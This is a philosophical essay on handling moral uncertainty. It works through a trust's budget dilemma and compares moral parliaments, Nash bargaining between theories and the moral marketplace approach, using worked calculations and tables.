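The *Saṃyutta Nikāya*, a collection of early Buddhist discourses, contains a version of the same objection. A brahmin named Uṇṇābha asks the monk Ānanda how anyone could abandon desire by means of desire, since the task would never end. In reply, Ānanda gets him to agree that he had wanted to come to the park and that this desire subsided when he arrived. The desire to be free of craving can likewise end when it reaches its goal.

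The symmetry between F and D is also a formal reason to think the procedure neutral, since swapping *g* and *q* turns each formula into the other. Suppose the trustees had credence 0.5 in each theory. A method that used only the scores and the credences, and treated the parties alike, couldn't favour F's delegate for representing desire, because nothing in its inputs would show which delegate did. Bias could still enter through the disagreement point, which is what happens if there is no deal. If the trust would go on granting wishes by default, F's delegate would have less to lose by holding out than D's. But any theory opposed to the default would have the same disadvantage, whatever its subject.

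Epictetus advises people to wish for things to happen as they do happen. A delegate who followed this literally would be content with any budget and so have nothing to bargain for. But the Stoics didn't think that contentment with results made choices arbitrary. Cicero, explaining their view in *De Finibus*, compares the wise person to an archer who does everything he can to aim straight, although hitting the target isn't his ultimate end. A Stoic delegate could likewise press for the craving programme as hard as the rules allow and accept the outcome without regret.

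The trust's options in the model are all ways of dividing money, whereas Buddhism and Stoicism are concerned first with the state of one's own mind. A Stoic trustee might care less about *q* than about whether her colleagues are anxious for their favourite programme to win. Because the trustees bargain only over the budget, she cannot ask them to give up that anxiety, even though granting the request would cost nothing.

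## Seats and votes in a moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone unsure about morality could imagine a parliament of moral theories, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Bostrom called it a kind of metaphor that seems to get things roughly right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what they decide. In Bostrom's example, a person has credence 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly let her live selfishly, but it might have her give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would use their limited influence where they thought it mattered most.

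Bostrom left many of the rules open. He wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully defined it, and he had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some of the gaps in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

### The procedure

The trustees have credence 0.9 in F and 0.1 in D, so their parliament of 100 has 90 delegates for F and 10 for D. Before each vote the delegates negotiate. They can propose new options, agree to back a compromise, or promise votes on one motion in return for votes on another. Each delegate then casts one vote for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

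The lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a party with 51 of the 100 delegates can ignore the other 49. In the lottery, each vote for another option adds a 1% chance of an outcome the party likes less, so even a party with 90 delegates has a reason to look for an option that the other 10 would also support.

In the last step, which was already in Bostrom's post, the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the person then takes whichever option has the most votes. Newberry and Ord want the lottery's incentive to compromise without the risk that a draw picks an option almost no delegate voted for.

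Because delegates vote as individuals, this procedure avoids the main defect of My Favourite Theory. If the trustees divide F into ten versions that agree about the budget, D's 10 delegates still face 90 opponents.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her own welfare and the curry worst. She has some credence in four theories, three of which are forms of utilitarianism that permit only the best option.

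| Theory | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (only humans count) | 40 | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare (pigs count, clams don't) | 30 | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Animal Welfare (pigs and clams count) | 10 | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| No Pork (eating pork is forbidden) | 20 | wrong | permissible | permissible |

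Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should eat the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and the 10 delegates for Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine, but nobody strongly objects to the curry.

It isn't clear why the 40 delegates for Human Welfare would agree to this. On their theory the curry is the worst of the three dishes, so any lottery over the menu is at least as good as a guaranteed curry. They would need something in return, such as a concession on another motion. They might not ask for much, since they have little at stake in one meal, but the example contains only one meal, so there is no other motion to trade on.

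Without a deal, the twist can give a result that most delegates oppose. Suppose the No Pork delegates, who don't mind whether Kira eats the linguine or the curry, vote with Animal Welfare for the curry. The pie then gets 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 30, so Kira eats the pie, even though it would lose 60 to 40 against either of the others. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of such decision rules, mentions this as a known flaw of plurality voting. The delegates' ignorance makes it worse here, because in the lottery they believe in, the pie has a 40% chance however its opponents divide their votes, so its opponents see no need to unite.

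The procedure works better if someone can think of a new dish. Suppose the kitchen could make a mushroom pie that Kira would enjoy almost as much as the pork. The Human Welfare delegates expect only a 40% chance of pork and at least a 10% chance of curry, so they would gain by proposing the pie. On the other three theories, the pie is at least as good as anything on the menu, so all 100 delegates would vote for it. If Human Welfare had 90 seats and Animal Welfare had the other 10, the Human Welfare delegates would have the same reason to seek the Animal Welfare delegates' support, but they would have to prefer the pie to a 90% chance of pork and a 10% chance of curry.

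### What ten delegates can do

Suppose the trustees put a single wish to a vote, and the only options are to grant or refuse it. F's 90 delegates vote to grant it and D's 10 vote to refuse. If a real lottery decided the vote, the trust would refuse the wish with probability 0.1. Under plurality voting, with or without the twist, D's delegates have no effect on the outcome. Negotiation can't help them, because any change in the odds that is better according to D is worse according to F.

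It also makes no difference how terrible granting the wish would be according to D. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, describes a person who has only one decision to make, perhaps on her deathbed. On one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B. On another, which she finds slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. The parliament chooses A. Another commenter suggests adding dummy motions that the delegates believe are real, so that they have something to trade, but admits that this is ugly.

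D's delegates have more influence when the motion is about the whole budget. If the only options are to spend everything on wishes or everything on craving, the delegates expect a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second. That lottery is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on F and −8 on D. Spending everything on pain relief scores 3 on both, so D's delegates would gladly accept it and F's would refuse. But suppose someone proposes spending three quarters of the budget on wishes and one quarter on pain relief:

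- on F: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 = 8.25
- on D: 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 3 = −6.75

Both scores are better than the lottery's. If all 100 delegates vote for the plan, it wins under the twist as well, and D's 10 delegates have moved a quarter of the budget. Both scores are also better than the lottery's under any plan that gives wishes between 5/7 and 11/13 of the money (about 71% to 85%) and the rest to pain relief. Choosing among these plans requires a theory of bargaining.

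Multiplying D's scores by a thousand wouldn't change this range, because it would multiply the values of the plan and the lottery equally. So D's delegates can't gain influence by claiming enormous stakes, as they could under expected choiceworthiness. The parliament can also prefer a mixed budget to any single programme, which expected choiceworthiness never does. Newberry and Ord count this ability to find compromises as an advantage, and anyone who thinks a torn donor should divide her money will agree.

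The deal works only if the delegates keep their promises. The table gives the expected scores on F and D, in that order, depending on whether each side votes for the compromise or goes back to its favourite programme.

| | D's delegates keep the deal | D's delegates vote for craving |
|---|---|---|
| F's delegates keep the deal | 8.25, −6.75 | 6.4, −5.1 |
| F's delegates vote for wishes | 9.8, −9.7 | 8, −8 |

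The deal is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by breaking it, whatever the other side does, yet both do worse if both break it. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, discuss the same weakness in lotteries among human voters and propose a conditional vote as a remedy. In their method, a voter who rates an option at 13 out of 100 approves of it only if fewer than 13% of voters fail to approve. F's delegates could then support the compromise on condition that everyone else did, and if D's delegates defected, F's votes would return to wishes. One can stipulate that delegates in an imaginary parliament keep their word, but the compromise then depends heavily on that stipulation.

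### Why seats are not power

Under majority rule, a theory with 10 of 100 seats can have more or less than a tenth of the power. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) gives the example of three blocs with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority and none has one alone, so all three have the same voting power. The same is true of blocs with 45, 45 and 10 seats.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index expresses this as a number. A bloc's index is the fraction of the possible combinations of yes votes from the other blocs in which adding its own would turn defeat into victory. For the bloc of 10, the other yes votes could come from neither large bloc, only the first, only the second, or both. Its support is decisive in the two cases where exactly one large bloc votes yes, so its index is 2/4. Each large bloc's index is also 2/4. But if the other 90 delegates form a single bloc, that bloc's index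 is 1 and the index of the bloc of 10 is 0.

Suppose F's delegates split into two groups of 45 because one version of F counts the wishes of the dead and the other doesn't. D's 10 delegates then decide the result of a motion to carry out dead people's wishes, but they are powerless again on a motion to close the whole wish programme, because both groups vote against it. The index doesn't reflect this difference because it assumes that each bloc votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. D's delegates might therefore have a good deal of influence over which wishes the trust grants but none over whether it grants any.

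*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) notes that even a faction with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision, and gives the Democrats in the polarised US Senate of the time as an example. Heitzig and colleagues measure a group's power by the probability of winning that it can guarantee to an option of its choice. By that measure, a real lottery gives D's delegates exactly a tenth of the power. The twist removes this guarantee, so the delegates have only what they can negotiate from opponents who believe the guarantee holds.

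### Why not hold the lottery

Actually drawing lots would restore the guarantee, but *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* has a good argument against it. Suppose an agent could shut down the internet forever, and 99.9% of its credence is in theories on which that would be terrible, but 0.1% is in a theory that condemns all technology. The paper points out that any lottery that weights theories by credence has some chance of choosing the shutdown, and if the agent draws again at every step, it will almost certainly choose it eventually. At one chance in a thousand per draw, this becomes more likely than not after about 700 draws. D's delegates, with one chance in ten per vote, would probably win at least one of the first seven votes.

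Drawing once, before the agent starts to act, wouldn't solve the problem, because different teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and people would have to draw again whenever they revised their credences.

A lottery is easier to accept for small decisions. Heitzig and Simmons remark that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that flipping coins for everyday decisions would be better, because the stakes are lower and the luck evens out. A trust that considers hundreds of small wishes might tolerate a lottery on each, but a one in ten chance of giving its entire budget to a programme the trustees think is probably harmful would be much harder to defend.

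### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord point out that one can describe the rival methods as parliaments too, with different voting systems. The last column of the table shows what the trust should do under each method if it must choose a single programme.

| Method | Voting system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides everything | wishes |
| Option most likely to be right | Delegates approve or reject each option, with no deals | wishes |
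| Expected choiceworthiness | Delegates score each option on a common scale, with no deals, and the highest total wins | depends on *k* |
| Lockhart's equal ranges | The same, but each delegate must score her worst option 0 and her best 1 | wishes |

Delegates in a parliament can negotiate, which none of the systems in the table allows. D's delegates won a quarter of the budget that way. This is a reply to a worry that Newberry and Ord acknowledge, that the idea of a parliament might add little if every method is some kind of parliament.

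If delegates can negotiate, we have to decide whether they may also misreport their preferences. Most voting systems sometimes reward this, and a negotiator can often get a better deal by pretending to care more than she does. William MacAskill replies, in a passage Rethink Priorities quotes, that theories are not agents and can't conceal how they rank the options. A person who misreported one of her own theories would only be deceiving herself. So we can require the delegates to state their true scores.

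This answers the worry about lying, but delegates who tell the truth can still make threats. D's delegates could announce that, unless F's delegates concede more, they will vote for an option that is slightly bad on D and catastrophic on F. Since F's delegates believe the lottery is real, they would take this as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's ban on blackmail is meant to exclude such threats, but it needs a way to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to make a deal. Banning all strategy would avoid this problem, but honest scoring without deals is just expected choiceworthiness again, so the delegates need to be only as strategic as bargaining requires.

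A majority could also use its votes to exclude the minority for good. According to the LessWrong thread, participants in two workshops on AI safety could not find a voting system that reliably prevented this. They imagined an AI that acts on several value systems and is deciding whether to build a successor with only some of them. Every delegate whose value system would be kept votes in favour. In the trust, F's delegates could propose writing wish-granting permanently into the deed, and the motion would pass by 90 votes to 10.

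### Deceived delegates

The procedure is odd because it depends on the delegates being wrong about how it works. Real members of parliament would notice that the lottery never took place. Newberry and Ord reply that the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know. Nobody is wronged, and the trustees aren't confused. They are working out what delegates would agree to under certain conditions.

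But those conditions need a defence. F's delegates accept a plan worth 8.25 on F only because they fear a lottery worth 8. If they knew the real rule, they would vote for wishes and get 10. So the trustees must think the lottery is a fair starting point for a compromise, even though they would never run it. That seems reasonable, since its odds match their credences. It is harder to explain why D's delegates should benefit from the lottery when a compromise exists but get nothing from it when the only options are yes and no.

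### Cycles

Another problem, which Newberry and Ord regard as a major theoretical defect, is that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Condorcet discovered this about majority voting in general. Suppose the trustees divide their credence equally among F, tranquilism and a third theory on which relieving pain matters most and granting wishes least.

| Theory | Delegates | Best | Second | Worst |
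|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | one third | wishes | pain relief | craving |
| Tranquilism | one third | craving | wishes | pain relief |
| Pain-first theory | one third | pain relief | craving | wishes |

Wishes beat pain relief by two to one in a vote, craving beats wishes by the same margin, and pain relief beats craving. A trust that starts by funding pain relief could therefore vote to switch to wishes, then to craving, then back to pain relief. If each change costs money, the trust ends up with its original programme and a smaller budget, which is worse on all three theories.

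The parliament could avoid this by settling all its decisions in one vote, but then the trustees would have to foresee every choice they will face. Newberry and Ord prefer to convene it for decisions of an ordinary size and accept some inconsistency. They add that a method that avoids fanaticism almost has to be intransitive. This makes the defect easier to forgive, though a timid method would avoid both fanaticism and intransitivity. Intransitivity doesn't affect the original trust, because F has 90 delegates. The option that ranks higher on F therefore wins every two-way vote, so there can be no cycle.

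### The problem of ideal government

Expected choiceworthiness takes its structure from a theory of risk that most decision theorists accept, but no theory of how to run a parliament is as widely accepted. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, objects that Bostrom's proposal is underspecified until someone says how the delegates bargain and vote. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They reply that this would not have surprised Plato, who modelled the just city on the just soul.

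The trustees can probably manage without an ideal constitution, but they need a rule about who sets the agenda. D's 10 delegates get nothing if F's delegates can insist on a yes-or-no vote about wishes, but they can redirect a quarter of the money if anyone may propose a mixed budget.

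## Nash bargaining between moral theories

In the parliament, the delegates for F and D would both rather have any plan that gave wishes between 71% and 85% of the budget than the lottery they expected, but the voting rules didn't single out one of these plans. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose one. In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) worked out what deal two people should expect to reach if they are perfectly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply a version of his solution to moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

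Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, while Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60. The two scales have no common unit, so these figures don't show that Bill did better.

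### The model

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the bargainers are the moral theories in which a person has some credence. Each theory scores the options on its own interval scale. The options include lotteries, so a trust that can fund either wishes or craving can also toss a coin between them. A lottery's score on a theory is the average of the scores of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

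The model also needs a disagreement point, which gives each theory's score if there is no deal. When two people haggle over a car, there is a fact about what happens if they fail to agree. Moral theories don't literally haggle, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for a disagreement point that makes the method give sensible results. The calculations below use one of their candidates, the worst score each theory could get. Other candidates can give a small theory much more or much less say.

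If *d*₁ is theory 1's score at the disagreement point and *p*₁ is the credence in theory 1, the person should choose the option *A* that maximises

(CW₁(*A*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (CW₂(*A*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

where ^ means "to the power of". Nash's own formula has no exponents, because his bargainers are equals. Exponents of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect as letting nine equal bargainers for F negotiate with one for D.

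Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which option comes out on top:

*p*₁ log(CW₁(*A*) − *d*₁) + *p*₂ log(CW₂(*A*) − *d*₂) + …

Nash bargaining is expected choiceworthiness with the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its score. Raising a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to its logarithm as raising it from 10 to 20. A small improvement for a theory that is doing badly can therefore outweigh a larger loss for one that is doing well, which is why the method favours compromises.

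The model assumes that every theory ranks gambles by expected utility, so it can't represent a Stoic who refuses to risk virtue for comfort at any odds. Expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

### Nash's axioms

Nash supported the product rule by showing that it is the only rule that meets all four of the conditions that Kaczmarek and colleagues list in words. Scale invariance means that stretching or shrinking one bargainer's scale doesn't change the deal. Pareto optimality means that no available option would make one bargainer better off than the deal does without making another worse off. Symmetry means that bargainers in identical positions do equally well. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing an option the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.

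To prove this, we measure each person's gain from the disagreement point, using units that put the option with the highest product of gains at (1, 1), as scale invariance permits. No option can now have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All the options therefore lie on one side of the line where the gains add up to 2, and we can draw a square around them that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the two people. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the bargainers to choose (1, 1). They have only some of the points in the square, but (1, 1) is one of them, so by the independence condition they should still choose it.

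Symmetry is the wrong condition for theories with unequal credences, and the version with exponents drops it and keeps the other three. Luce and Raiffa objected to the independence condition because a person who could have hoped for more may reasonably hold out for more, even if the option she hoped for is no longer available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this objection has about as much force for theories as for people, but it seems weaker for theories, since they don't hope for anything.

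### Two opposed options

Suppose the trustees can only grant or refuse a single wish. Because the units don't matter, we can score granting it as 1 on F and 0 on D, and refusing it as 0 on F and 1 on D. If the trustees grant it with probability *x*, F's gain is *x* and D's is 1 − *x*, so they should maximise

0.9 log *x* + 0.1 log(1 − *x*)

At the maximum, 0.9/*x* equals 0.1/(1 − *x*), so *x* is 0.9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that when two theories disagree about two options, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the solution is a lottery that gives each theory's preferred option a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Newberry and Ord's delegates expect the same lottery, so the objections to actually drawing lots apply here too.

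The result also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Greaves imagines someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable to abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If she maximized expected choiceworthiness, she would probably abstain. Under the bargaining solution, she should eat meat with 90% probability, even if the wrong were as grave as murder.

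### Three options

Adding a third option can change the bargaining outcome a great deal. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. The disagreement point is (0, 0). If the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, Nash bargaining selects the compromise over the other two options and every lottery over the options.

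Outside that range, the solution mixes the compromise with the likelier theory's favourite. Let the credences be 0.9 and 0.1, and let *y* be the probability of the compromise. The gains are 1 − 0.3*y* and 0.7*y*, and the sum of logarithms is highest when

0.27/(1 − 0.3*y*) = 0.1/*y*

which gives *y* = 1/3. The less likely theory's own favourite has no chance at all, but that theory still does better than in a lottery at the credences, with an expected score of about 0.23 instead of 0.1. The likelier theory scores 0.9 either way.

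If we take these scores at face value, expected choiceworthiness also favours the compromise when credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The compromise has an expected score of 0.7 whatever the credences, while the first option's expected score equals the credence in the first theory. Above 0.7, expected choiceworthiness switches completely to the first option, whereas the bargain moves towards it gradually.

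### The bargain over the trust's budget

F's worst plan is to spend everything on craving, and D's is to spend everything on wishes. Each scores −10 on its own theory, so the disagreement point is −10 for both. No budget would produce both scores at once, so this point serves only as a baseline.

With F at 0.9, the best plan divides the money between wishes and pain relief. If wishes get *g* and pain relief gets the rest, the score on F is 3 + 7*g* and the score on D is 3 − 13*g*. The gains over the baseline are 13 + 7*g* and 13 − 13*g*, so the trustees should maximise

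0.9 log(13 + 7*g*) + 0.1 log(13 − 13*g*)

At the maximum, 6.3/(13 + 7*g*) = 1.3/(13 − 13*g*), so *g* = 5/7. About 71% of the budget goes to wishes and 29% to pain relief. The table compares this plan with others.

| Plan | Gain on F | Gain on D | Product, with exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to wishes | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% wishes, 10% pain relief | 19.3 | 1.3 | 14.7 |
| 71% wishes, 29% pain relief | 18 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
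| Half wishes, half pain relief | 16.5 | 6.5 | 15.0 |
| All to pain relief | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| All to craving | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The first row shows why D has any influence. If a plan leaves some theory with its worst score, the product is zero, however little credence the trustees give that theory. They would therefore put at least a little money into pain relief even if they thought D had a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

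The winning plan scores 8 on F, the same as the parliament's lottery, and −6.3 on D, compared with −8 from the lottery. So the whole benefit of compromising goes to D, and the winning plan is the best on D of all the plans that F's delegates could accept in the parliament.

If *p* is the credence in D, the same calculation gives wishes a share of 1 − 20*p*/7, as long as *p* is no more than 0.35. Each extra percentage point of credence in D takes about 2.9% of the budget away from wishes. The last column of the next table shows the result if the trustees instead maximise expected choiceworthiness after giving the two theories' scores equal ranges.

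| Credence in D | Nash bargain: wishes | Nash bargain: pain relief | Averaging with equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 3% | all to wishes |
| 0.05 | 86% | 14% | all to wishes |
| 0.1 | 71% | 29% | all to wishes |
| 0.2 | 43% | 57% | all to wishes |
| 0.3 | 14% | 86% | all to wishes |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | all to pain relief |

Under both methods, the whole budget goes to pain relief once the credence in D reaches 0.35. Below that, D affects how the money is divided only under the bargain. But the programme to free people from craving, which is the best use of the money according to D, gets nothing until the credence in D exceeds 0.65.

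### Rescaling D and dividing it

Suppose someone insists that everything matters a thousand times more on D than the trustees had assumed. D's worst score becomes −10,000, and every plan's gain on D becomes a thousand times larger. Since D's exponent is 0.1, this multiplies every plan's product by 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so the same plan still has the highest product. Under expected choiceworthiness, this change would send the entire budget to craving.

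So the trustees no longer need to know *k*, which was the main difficulty with averaging. Kaczmarek and colleagues think it a virtue of bargaining that a theory can't take over a decision by attaching huge numbers to it. But sometimes the two theories' numbers can be compared. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count share a scale, and a bargain between their theories makes no use of it.

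Scale invariance also leads to a strange result for indifferent theories. Greaves points out that the method gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The gain on such a theory is always zero, so every option's product is zero and all the options tie. The obvious fix is to leave that theory out of the bargain. A Stoic delegate who is content with any budget would then have no influence, which seems right. But if she came to think one budget very slightly better than the others, she would immediately have influence in proportion to the person's credence in her theory.

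Using credences as exponents avoids a problem with My Favourite Theory, under which dividing a theory into versions can change the result. If the trustees divide D into ten versions that score every plan alike, each version has credence 0.01. Raising D's gain to the power 0.01 for each version and multiplying the ten results gives D's gain to the power 0.1, as before the division, so the budget stays the same.

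Under Nash's original formula, which has no exponents, the outcome depends on how many bargainers represent each theory. One bargainer for F and one for D would agree to spend everything on pain relief. If D had ten bargainers instead, 74% of the budget would go to craving and the rest to pain relief, even though the trustees believed no more strongly in D. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the formula without exponents but bring in credences through the disagreement point.

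### Options that nobody would choose

Bargaining is open to the same trouble that Lockhart's equal ranges ran into when the law forbade the craving programme. The independence condition doesn't prevent it, because the condition assumes that the disagreement point stays where it is. Although the 71–29 plan gives craving no money, forbidding that programme raises F's worst score from −10 to 3, because the worst remaining option for F is to spend everything on pain relief. Only two opposed options remain, so the solution divides the money in proportion to the credences, with 90% for wishes and 10% for pain relief. D therefore loses almost two thirds of its influence.

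Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a related case, in which a grant-maker, Abdullah, is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
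| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat study can affect how Abdullah chooses among the other options, though it surely shouldn't, because it is absurd on both theories. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat study, the worst scores would be 10 and 0, and the solution would be to fund the eradication programme. With it, the worst score on the all-species theory is −50. The products, before taking square roots, are then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication, so he funds cash instead. The all-species theory loses influence because having no deal would now be worse according to that theory. A delegate could exploit this by proposing something that the other side found appalling, which is close to the blackmail that Bostrom wanted to forbid.

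Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each theory's worst score only among options that no other option beats on every theory. This removes the rat study from the calculation. It doesn't help the trustees with the ban on the craving programme, because that programme is the best option on D, so no option beats it on both theories. The same repair is available for methods that equalise the spread of theories' scores, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge the two approaches about equal on this point.

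### Splitting the budget or tossing a coin

Under expected choiceworthiness, Jane had to give her whole fortune to deworming, although many people in her position would want to split it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar donor, James, who is torn between relieving poverty and helping animals. If the good done according to each theory increases linearly with the money given, the bargaining solution is to split the money in proportion to his credences in the theories.

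But the method scores splitting the money the same as a lottery weighted by his credences, in which the winning cause gets everything. The formula uses only the expected score on each theory, which is the same for both. Similarly, the trustees' dividing the budget 71–29 scores the same as a lottery with a 71% chance of spending it all on wishes and a 29% chance of spending it all on pain relief. People who want to split their donations wouldn't usually be just as happy with a lottery, so the formula doesn't measure their reason for splitting.

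The Nash bargaining solution is averse to moral risk, favouring options that do fairly well in expectation on every theory. But it is indifferent to risk within a theory, so an act that is a gamble between a very good and a very bad result on every theory can do as well as one that is safe on every theory. Suppose there are two equally credible theories, a disagreement point of 0 and two acts. The first act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other if a fair coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The second scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second however the coin lands. Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. The bargaining solution favours the first act because its expected score is 1.5 on each theory, which gives a credence-weighted product of 1.5, compared with about 1.41 for the second.

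A rule that breaks ties in favour of splitting would help only with exact ties. If making two grants instead of one cost James 1% of his budget, the formula would favour the coin. Another defence is that if thousands of donors each toss a weighted coin, the total will be split in about the right proportions anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this confuses the question of how one person should handle her moral doubt with the question of how a large group should coordinate. Greaves adds that people feel the same pull towards splitting when their doubt is about facts, such as which of two charities works better, and the bargaining solution gives them no reason to split then.

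Someone who wants to split the money can instead say that the first pounds given to a cause do more good than the last. Expected choiceworthiness would then support a split too. That is a good explanation in many real cases, but not in cases like the trust's, where each extra pound does as much good as the one before.

### Independence

The bargaining formula violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is different from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence requires that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option. So a coin toss between two equally good options should be no better than either. But spending everything on wishes and spending everything on craving both have a product of zero, while a fair coin toss between them gives each theory a gain of 10, for a product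 of 10.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, regard this as disqualifying. They rely on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a decision-maker who obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and always respects the theories' unanimous verdicts must maximise some weighted sum of the theories' scores, with the same weights in every decision. Each Nash solution maximises some weighted sum, but the weights can differ between decisions.

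In their example, a person with equal credence in two theories first faces two options that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), then two that score (2, 0) and (0, 1). In both cases the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. The first toss is optimal only if the two theories have equal weight, and the second toss only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first. Because of this inconsistency, her two tosses have a total expected score of 1.5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, when she could have had 2 and 1 by following the second theory in the first decision and the first theory in the second.

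Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation of Independence as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness must break some axiom of expected utility theory. Independence is also less compelling when a choice affects several parties. A parent with one treat and two children may be equally happy for either child to have it, yet prefer to toss a coin. But her reason is fairness to the children, and we don't owe fairness to moral theories. The better defence of the bargain would be to deal with both decisions together, because it then wouldn't select the pair of coin tosses.

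### From tentative rejection to an open question

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, which equalises the spread of the theories' scores. Like bargaining, this version has the main advantage of not needing a common scale. They preferred it partly because of the form of risk aversion that makes a weighted coin as good as a split, and partly because the bargaining solution can depend on whether a person considers her choices separately or together. They thought the best case for bargaining was that it resists fanaticism somewhat better, though not completely, and they weren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake.

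Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's published verdict, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining. They conclude that it is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than expected choiceworthiness, and they leave the choice open. In the trustees' case, 29% of the budget depends on that choice.

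## Giving each theory a share of the resources

The bargain that moved 29% of the trust's budget to pain relief took each theory's worst score as its disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge the choice of disagreement point only by whether its results look sensible. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from ownership instead. On their Moral Marketplace Theory, a person imagines that each moral theory she takes seriously has a representative who owns a share of her resources equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they please or contract with one another, and the person should do whatever they together do.

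Two of the paper's three authors had already worked on the idea separately. Plant (2022) described it informally in *Wheeling and dealing* as bargaining between parts of oneself, and Lloyd developed it in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* as a system of property and trade.

### Splitting a fortune

All three versions aim to support Proportionality, the principle that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as the theory recommends. The main example, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up, is Jane, the donor with credence 0.6 in a theory that favours deworming and 0.4 in one that favours soup kitchens. Deworming neither helps nor hinders soup kitchens, so the two representatives have nothing to offer each other. One spends 60% of the fortune on deworming and the other 40% on soup kitchens.

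Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that the case is special, because the two causes don't interfere with each other and on both theories this is among the most important choices Jane will ever face. But they think many people share the intuition, and some act on it. For example, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, fund several "worldviews" at once through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

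The bargains in the previous section sometimes give a proportional split too, but Lloyd shows that they don't have to. Suppose a banker who gives away her earnings has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. On the health theory, the value of health spending rises with the square root of its share of the money. Getting 36% for certain is then as good as a 60% chance of getting everything, since √0.36 = 0.6. If the disagreement point is a lottery for the whole sum, with odds that match the credences, the health theory's bargainer will settle for much less than 60% to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The Nash solution gives health only about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because of its attitude to risk. When each representative owns her share outright, there is no lottery, so the split stays at 60–40.

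### Two programmes that cancel out

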